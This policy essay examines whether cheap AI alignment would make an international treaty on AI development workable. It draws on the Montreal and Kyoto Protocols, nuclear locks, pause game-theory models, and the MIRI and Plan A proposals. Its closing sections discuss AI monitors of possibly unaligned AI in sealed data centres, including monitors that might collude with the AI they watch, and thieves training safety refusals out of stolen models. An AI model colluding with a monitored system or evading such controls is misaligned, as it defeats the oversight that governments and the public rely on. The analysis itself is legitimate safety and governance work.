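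CFCs had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, but this only partly explains why the treaty on CFCs was more successful. The substitutes were only partly ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, and the CFC and fossil fuel treaties differed even more in their benefits than in their costs. The contrast would be stronger evidence that cheap alignment could make restraint on method feasible if cheap substitutes fully explained it.

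### What the two treaties were worth to the United States

Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the expected costs and benefits of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols for the United States. The Montreal figures are Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates taken from Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, and the Kyoto figures are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives both in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

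| Treaty and who complies | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Swapping the costs of the two treaties is a quick test of the simple explanation. If Montreal had cost as much as Kyoto, $325 billion, the United States would still have gained $11 for every dollar it spent. It would still have lost $9 billion on Kyoto at Montreal's cost of $21 billion. Adjusting for inflation would not reverse either result. On these estimates, Montreal cost about one-fifteenth as much as Kyoto, but its benefits were about 300 times larger.

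Nearly all of the Montreal Protocol's benefits came from better health. The EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. Projections that far ahead are uncertain, and Sunstein accepts that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But the EPA would have had to exaggerate the benefits 170-fold for the treaty's costs to outweigh them.

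The United States stood to gain little from the Kyoto Protocol because the treaty left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required only modest cuts from the others. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by just 0.03°C by 2100. They also found that it could cost the United States between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the expected benefit to the United States.

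Other writers dispute this assessment of Kyoto. Magraw (2008), a lawyer who led the Center for International Environmental Law, replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis cannot produce meaningful results for climate change. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), Barrett argued that the world as a whole should gain more from the Kyoto cuts than it paid, provided countries made them cost-effectively. Sunstein does not vouch for any of the figures. He uses them to show how the treaties looked to American officials and senators, whose beliefs could decide a vote even if they were mistaken.

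According to the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because by 2100 the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent with no controls and by 49 per cent if the United States acted alone, but by only 1.2 per cent if all parties complied.

### What could replace CFCs in 1987?

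CFCs were easier to give up in spray cans than in other uses. American consumers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most sprays. American production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95 per cent, at little cost.

This cheap alternative did not produce a treaty. When the United States asked other countries in 1983 to adopt the same ban, European governments refused. They doubted the science, and their voters cared less about the ozone layer than Americans did. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, so the ban would have hurt it while requiring almost nothing more of the United States. The British government also listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers.

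CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some air conditioners already used HCFC-22, a related chemical that does much less damage to the ozone layer. But HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in most new refrigerators and cars, was not yet in large-scale production. So governments signed the Montreal Protocol partly because they expected substitutes to arrive. To allow time for this, they agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The EPA's estimate of $21 billion was a forecast of what the whole change would cost the United States.

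American producers had begun to change their position in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on safe substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein says the reasons remain unclear. The company may also have worried about its reputation, and it made little profit from CFCs. It may have seen a chance to sell the replacements abroad, where it had an advantage over competitors. European officials suspected that the US government wanted strict controls because American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

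Regulation also helped create the substitutes it depended on. The spray-can ban left American producers with less to lose from further limits and more reason to innovate. The prospect of a treaty then gave them reason to expect customers in other countries. Suppose a company must spend $500 million to develop a substitute that would earn $200 million at home and $400 million abroad. If foreign customers can keep buying CFCs, the company loses $300 million, so it has no reason to begin. If a treaty requires them to switch, the company makes a profit of $100 million.

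Technical innovation brought the final cost below the forecast, although Sunstein does not separate the progress that regulation caused from what would have happened anyway. As the substitutes improved, governments sought stricter limits. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out several CFCs entirely, and ICI, which had helped to keep Britain sceptical, now saw a business opportunity in the replacements. The first agreement was reached while the substitutes were still being developed, and it helped to make a stricter one affordable.

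### Penalties and payments

Sunstein's account works best for the United States. Many poorer countries expected to gain less, partly because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and their demand for refrigerators was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 per cent of all CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years, then required them to halve it over the next ten. Richer countries also set up a fund, initially of $400 million, to help poorer ones.

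The treaty penalised countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with them, which cut them off from the main suppliers. The trade rules also addressed one of DuPont's fears, that production would move to countries that had not signed.

Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and its own share of the benefit is 2. Joining the treaty would leave it 3 worse off, so it stays out. If it would receive a payment of 1 for joining and lose trade worth 3 by staying out, joining leaves it 2 worse off and staying out leaves it 3 worse off, so it joins. If a better substitute then lowers the cost of giving up CFCs from 5 to 3, joining leaves the country only 1 worse off before any payment or penalty. The other parties still have to offer a payment or threaten a penalty, but a much smaller one than before.

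Money alone did not make Kyoto succeed. In 2001, donors led by the European Union pledged $410 million a year to help developing countries under the climate agreements, more in a single year than Montreal's entire initial fund. But Kyoto had no trade sanctions. Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) credits Montreal's success to credible sanctions and well-designed ways of securing compliance. His earlier *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) argues that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this might lack credibility and legitimacy.

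Cheap substitutes probably made the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions more credible. A country that refuses to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty gives up a small market. If it refused to buy anything made with fossil fuels, it would harm itself almost as much as its target, so the target might not believe the threat. Magraw similarly objects to comparing the two treaties because a much broader range of activities causes climate change than depletes the ozone layer.

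Kyoto also shows that a rule can cost little because it requires very little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level after an economic collapse had already reduced them to 70 per cent of that level. The fifteen countries then in the European Union met their joint target by the 2012 deadline, although only three had reached their own targets by 2003 and Sunstein had expected most to fail. Canada's target was 6 per cent below its 1990 level, but its emissions were 24 per cent above that level in 2003, and it withdrew from the treaty. Governments could make an AI rule as easy to meet as Russia's target by defining "aligned" so loosely that the systems they already planned to build would qualify.

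### How closely CFCs resemble unaligned AI

The Montreal Protocol limited how people could refrigerate food, by eventually requiring different chemicals, but not how much they could refrigerate. A few large companies made most CFCs, as a few companies now build most of the leading AI systems. In both cases, a country can also protect its people by changing its own behaviour, though this does not protect them from other countries' behaviour.

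The Kyoto Protocol is closer to a restraint on the pace of AI development, because it limited a by-product of most economic activity. The comparison is imperfect, because cheap clean energy would let an economy grow while its emissions fell, but cheap alignment would not make a pause easier in the same way.

A government can also test a sample to tell whether a factory is making a CFC, but it has no comparable test for whether an AI system is aligned. Ozone loss builds up over decades, so the parties could start with a 50% cut and tighten the rule three years later. If an unaligned AI system could cause irreversible harm soon after its release, governments might not get a chance to strengthen a first agreement that covered only half of the problem.

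The largest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agreement is how much a violator could gain. If the United States had broken the Montreal Protocol completely, it would have saved about $21 billion over many years, less than 1 per cent of its economic output in 1985 alone. Some traders did smuggle CFCs after the treaty, but cheap refrigerant could not help a country dominate a rival. A country that secretly skips alignment might gain a military or economic lead that no later trade penalty could undo. Even the Montreal Protocol was at first less strict about halons, ozone-depleting chemicals that armed forces used to put out fires in tanks and aircraft. The 1987 agreement froze their use from 1992 but did not require cuts.

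### Sharing nuclear safety with a rival

Nuclear weapons are a better test of cases where power is at stake, because a country can want its rival's weapons to be safe without wanting the rival to be stronger. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union using such locks too. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly hoping that Moscow would copy it. They didn't share the design, but Soviet engineers were capable of building their own version.

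From 1991, the United States gave more practical help by paying for secure containers, railway wagons and storage sites to protect the weapons the Soviet Union had left behind. The successor states needed the money, and none of the equipment made the weapons more powerful.

The United States had less success sharing nuclear security measures with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on protecting nuclear material, but the exchange collapsed at the end of the decade amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons, but not permissive action links.

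Secrecy, distrust and legal concerns were the obstacles, rather than the price of the locks. The most effective locks sit deep inside a weapon, so fitting them would have meant discussing designs that neither country wanted to reveal. Pakistan feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons. American lawyers worried that the transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. A reliable lock could also have encouraged Pakistan to keep more weapons assembled and ready to use, a form of risk compensation.

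An alignment method that rivals could learn from a published paper would resemble the public description of the locks, because each country could apply it privately to its own models. If the method required outside engineers to inspect or alter a model, governments might refuse it even if it were free, for the same reasons that stopped the transfer to Pakistan.

### Restraint when the alternative was expensive

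States have sometimes given up powerful technologies without a cheap replacement. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on how one counts, and abandoned most of them, even though a nuclear deterrent has no cheap substitute. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up their programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, whose protection they depended on. Going without the weapons was still a major sacrifice, but defying the United States could have done them more harm.

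Many other cases of apparent restraint may have required little sacrifice. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. But these countries already had nuclear weapons that could destroy any city, so they gave up little. The United States also abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous and very expensive.

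It is hard to say how common real restraint has been. Weapons that governments built are well known, while proposals they rejected often survive only in obscure records, so people may underestimate how often states hold back. Surviving records do not always show why a government rejected a technology. Officials may have feared its risks, lost an internal argument over money, or decided that it would never work. Restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of investment before it earned anything, when one institution controlled the whole project and could cancel it, or when the public disliked it. AI, by contrast, already earns large sums, and several competing companies are developing it.

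Countries may break a treaty even when they would lose little by complying, if cheating is hard to detect. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, having judged that they added little to its nuclear arsenal, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme, which continued for about two decades. It also had a vast nuclear arsenal, so it would have given up little more than the United States had, but its leaders thought the advantage of cheating was worth the small chance of being caught.

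Low cost was therefore not enough in that case, or in the years when Europe refused to ban CFC sprays. The abandoned nuclear programmes suggest that it is not strictly necessary either, if a powerful ally can offer protection or threaten to withdraw it. No outside power could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China over AI, so low cost may matter more for them. We cannot tell from the Montreal Protocol how much more, because promising substitutes came with large health benefits, few producers, trade penalties and payments, and we cannot separate their effects. But its history gives negotiators a reason not to wait for cheap alignment, because an early agreement can create the demand that pays for a better method.

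## What would a treaty still need if alignment were cheap?

Even if a treaty required an alignment method that added only 2 per cent to the cost of an AI system, each country would want to know whether its rivals were using it. Governments can check a limit on the pace of AI development largely by counting chips and watching data centres. To check whether a rival was following a rule about alignment methods, they would also need to know how it trained its systems and whether the training worked.

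### What inspectors can see

Restraint on the pace of AI development is easier to check because fast progress needs a lot of hardware. Developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. Governments could control the movement of chips or build monitoring features into them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that nobody was running a hidden one.

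Inspectors can learn much less from the same hardware about how a model is trained. Two data centres may have identical chips, draw the same power and run for the same number of weeks, even if one is training an aligned model and the other an unaligned one. Inspectors would have to establish that the developer used the approved method, that the method works on that kind of system, and that the system in use is still the one they examined.

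Training records would help with the first of these tasks, and developers used to publish more of them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training procedure in detail in 2020, and recommends a return to that openness. But a record shows only that a developer followed a particular procedure. Developers still struggle to prove, even to themselves, that the resulting system is aligned.

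An approved system can also change after the inspectors leave. Huang and colleagues needed only minutes for safety training. If a developer can undo that training as quickly, a model could pass an inspection and be unsafe later the same day.

### When tests accuse the innocent

Cheap alignment does allow weaker tests to deter cheating. In the earlier compliance example, a country's position in AI was worth 100 to it and the penalty for cheating was 40. Suppose a test flags 30 per cent of countries that skip alignment, but also 25 per cent of those that don't. Cheating then raises a country's chance of being penalised by 5 percentage points, which adds 2 to its expected penalty. That is just enough to deter cheating if the alignment tax is 2 per cent, because skipping alignment saves the country 2. It is far too little if the tax is 10 per cent and the saving is 10.

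An honest country, however, would expect to lose 25 per cent of 40, or 10, to false accusations. That is five times the cost of alignment, so the country might refuse to sign. Halving the penalty would halve this loss, but the treaty would then no longer deter cheating. Only a more accurate test would solve both problems.

False alarms are a danger under a limit on the pace of AI development too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty to halt AI development and acknowledges that inspectors may find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. But inspectors can at least count chips, and a disagreement about the count is much easier to settle than one about a model's goals.

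### How long could a pause last?

Even accurate monitoring costs money and has to work quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two rival countries would pay enough for monitoring to sustain a pause, in which both stop advancing AI capabilities but continue safety research. One country, the follower, is six months behind the other, and either might secretly resume development. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country before it pays for monitoring.

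| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, countries in the treaty face a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can let a country discover a violation in time to restart its own programme, which it has good reason to do because racing is then worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. If it restarts, the violator also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

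If *q* is the chance that cheating is discovered in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. A mutual pause is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than a mutual pause when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

"In time" means within the response window. For a violation by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any delay before the leader can restart. If monitors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, the chance of at least one discovery in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the *m* required. For a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that minimum rate, monitors would take about 31 months on average to find a violation.

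Each country also has to think the monitoring is worth its price. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so neither will pay for *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. This gives Gan's condition for cooperation:

cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ each country's gain from cooperating.

At these prices, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

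The window starts at 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because the follower makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer are left as it approaches a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins later therefore starts from the same capability but advances faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. It falls below the required 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause.

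The next table shows how this date changes in Gan's illustrative calibration, which assumes a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
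| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation fails from the start |

In the third row, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned pause would then end before a secret programme could catch up. Cooperation does not break down at that date.

Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring as examples, so the dates are not forecasts. He also fixed the response window for a violation by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may last only until month 12.4. The model also assumes that monitors never make false accusations and that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited out the full 36 months, but the leader would still reach the final level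 of capability first.

The least monitoring that deters cheating would also leave a country that cheated anyway with a 68 per cent chance of escaping discovery in time. Cutting this chance to 10 per cent with a 12-month window would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The table leaves out one remedy for the shrinking window. If the parties also stopped adding chips, a secret programme would gain nothing by starting later, and the window would stay at 12 months.

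### Why safer racing can end a pause

Equal safety research extends the pause because it reduces risk only while the countries cooperate. If the treaty breaks down, the follower goes back to its own weaker safety programme. In Gan's example, this research lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and leaves the other risks unchanged. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat.

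An alignment method that everyone could use would also make racing safer. Gan assumes a 10 per cent risk if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Suppose the method halves all three risks. By his formulas, a mutual pause is then worth 2.65, a race 1.6 and successful cheating 3.7. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.05, so the countries will pay for less monitoring, while the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 50 per cent. The response window would have to be almost 18 months, but it is only 12 months at the start, so the agreement could not begin.

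Gan gets a similar result when he replaces the risks he chose with risks from his simulation of AI development. If development at full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation can hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. A 75 per cent chance also limits cooperation, because a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, until month 10.4.

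### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what two firms would need to know about each other. The firms can only decide when to stop for good, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing. The risk of disaster comes from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the technology they have already built.

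If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop advancing their technology by the time the disaster rate reaches the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits. For example, if progress would raise profits by 10 per cent a year, both stop by the time the disaster rate reaches 10 per cent a year. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too. Cheap alignment that lowered the risk at every level of technology would let the firms advance further before reaching this point.

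The result changes if each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. When the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to respond soon if it stops. When the delay is short enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may race somewhat too far before stopping.

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival will never stop. They study firms that would already prefer to stop if their rival did. If each firm has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

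When rivals trust each other moderately, faster detection can make a firm less willing to stop first, because it loses little by waiting if it will soon learn whether its rival has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only once detection is fast enough. A treaty could avoid some of this waiting by having both sides stop on the same date, with inspectors already in place.

All these results concern an act that a rival can observe. A company that shuts down a training run uses less power and leaves chips idle, but adopting an alignment method produces no such signs. The long delays and low trust that cause problems in this model may therefore be harder to avoid under a rule that requires companies to use an alignment method.

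### Two designs for a treaty

Two detailed proposals would restrain AI development first to give alignment research time to catch up. MIRI's proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, released in July 2026. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A*.

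| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training run above 10²⁴ calculations; official approval for any above 10²²; a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, then a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts |
| Inspections | Monitoring of every site with more than 16 leading chips; interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers | Joint control of new chips; audits of data centres that hold at least 98.5% of existing chips |
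| Conditions for resuming | Years of success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse | Great confidence that AI is aligned, perhaps by about 2040 |
| Source of safety until then | Nobody builds more capable AI | Secure data centres contain AI that may not be aligned |

MIRI's ceiling on training computation is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Sixteen leading chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years to reach that ceiling if each did 500 trillion useful calculations a second. The agreement could therefore leave the owners of small clusters alone at first.

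Better algorithms would gradually undermine that exemption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, it would have fallen by a factor of 81, and the same 16 chips could do the four-year job in about 18 days. This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep track of.

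MIRI's agreement also restricts method to a small extent. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized training runs it permits use only approved techniques. A new technique would be evidence of forbidden research, so the check is meant to protect the limit on pace and does not establish that the resulting model is aligned.

A cheap alignment method would not by itself end MIRI's proposed halt. Researchers would still have to build a record of success over several years, and governments might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before they let development resume. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They doubt that AI can safely shorten it by doing the alignment research, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

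Plan A takes that gamble with safeguards. It would let AI reach the level of top human experts, then put vast numbers of copies to work on alignment. Because the copies might not be aligned, they would stay in sealed data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these safeguards would not contain a superintelligence.

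Plan A cannot wait forever for alignment to succeed. Alexander notes that arms control treaties often collapse, and that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually, dangerous AI might need no more hardware than a university can afford, and inspectors could not then find all such hardware. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve alignment in time under present conditions.

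Cheap alignment would therefore help Plan A more than it would help MIRI's agreement, because it could end the pause before any of these dangers grew. The planned pause from 2035 to 2040 is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's unmodified example. The pause's inspectors would also depend on monitoring equipment that Alexander says would take one or two years to develop.

Neither design gives countries an easy way to settle disputes about method. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, cites an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that countries would hesitate to sign a treaty with no better procedure.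 One of the plan's authors replied that the procedure would still improve on the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better one.

Under a rule that permits only aligned systems, this kind of dispute could arise with every important new technique, even if alignment were cheap. The stakes would be high under Plan A, because each country could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own. Any alarm would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree, whereas nuclear powers can watch for missiles on radar. The United States and China could work out a procedure for these disputes in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, but talks alone would not give either side access to the other's data centres.

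### Hold-outs, small developers and stolen models

If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If the United States and China both paused but others carried on, the next rival might catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants the two powers to recruit almost every other country. They would deny chips to countries that stayed out, impose sanctions, and disrupt dangerous projects if nothing else worked.

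Alexander expects little resistance, since the companies that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend on them. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own leverage, and would demand exemptions, security guarantees or access to technology in return for their help. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, so its refusal could weaken the whole inspection system.

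A hold-out country would find a rule requiring a cheap alignment method easier to accept than a pause, especially if the other parties gave it the method free. But cheap alignment would not make inspections less intrusive, since a country with secret military projects would reveal as much to inspectors under a 2 per cent alignment tax as under a 40 per cent one. According to the critique of Plan A, the plan's monitoring would also let governments read most of what people ask AI, because only a tiny share of the world's computing power could run with full privacy.

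Cheap alignment would help more with small developers, who are too numerous to inspect closely. Most would have no financial reason to skip it. But if 1,000 developers could build a dangerous system and 99 per cent of them followed a rule requiring alignment, ten would not. Some of the ten might be careless, and others might want an AI that ignores safety rules.

Someone who steals a powerful model doesn't need the chips or skill to train one. An aligned model may refuse to do harm at first, but the thief can try to train that behaviour out of it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop development before dangerous models exist, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

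Plan A would instead limit the flow of data out of each site so severely that copying a model would take decades. For example, a 10-terabyte model would take about 32 years to leave at 10 kilobytes a second. But that rate carries fewer than 2,000 words a second, which is very little for a data centre with many customers. A site that sent out more data would have to check that none of it contained pieces of the model.

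### Could aligned AI enforce the treaty?

If people could build AI that both sides trusted, it might help verify and enforce a treaty. Carl Shulman discusses trustworthy AI as an enforcer in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. An AI inspector could examine a rival's confidential code and report only whether it had found a violation. If it could also shut down a secret programme at once, cheating would gain a country almost nothing, and it would matter much less that its rivals had little time to respond.

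Plan A ends with a version of this idea. Once people were very certain that AI was aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give it control of nuclear weapons and other powers that could destroy the agreement. Human leaders would still decide everyday policy, but the AI would refuse orders to launch missiles without cause or to support a coup.

An AI that obeys the country that built it would be useless for enforcing a treaty. The enforcer would have to be loyal to the treaty, and each government would want proof that the other had not trained it to overlook certain violations. Pakistan similarly feared that American nuclear locks might contain hidden switches. A cheap alignment method would make a treaty enforcer less expensive to build, but governments could not trust it without evidence of alignment that they lack today, so it could not police the first treaty.

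Governments could rely on less trustworthy AI monitors, and so start using them sooner, if several systems from different countries watched the same data centre. If three monitors each missed 20 per cent of violations, and their errors were independent, all three would miss a violation less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they shared a flaw, or cooperated with the AI they were monitoring, the second and third monitors might add nothing.
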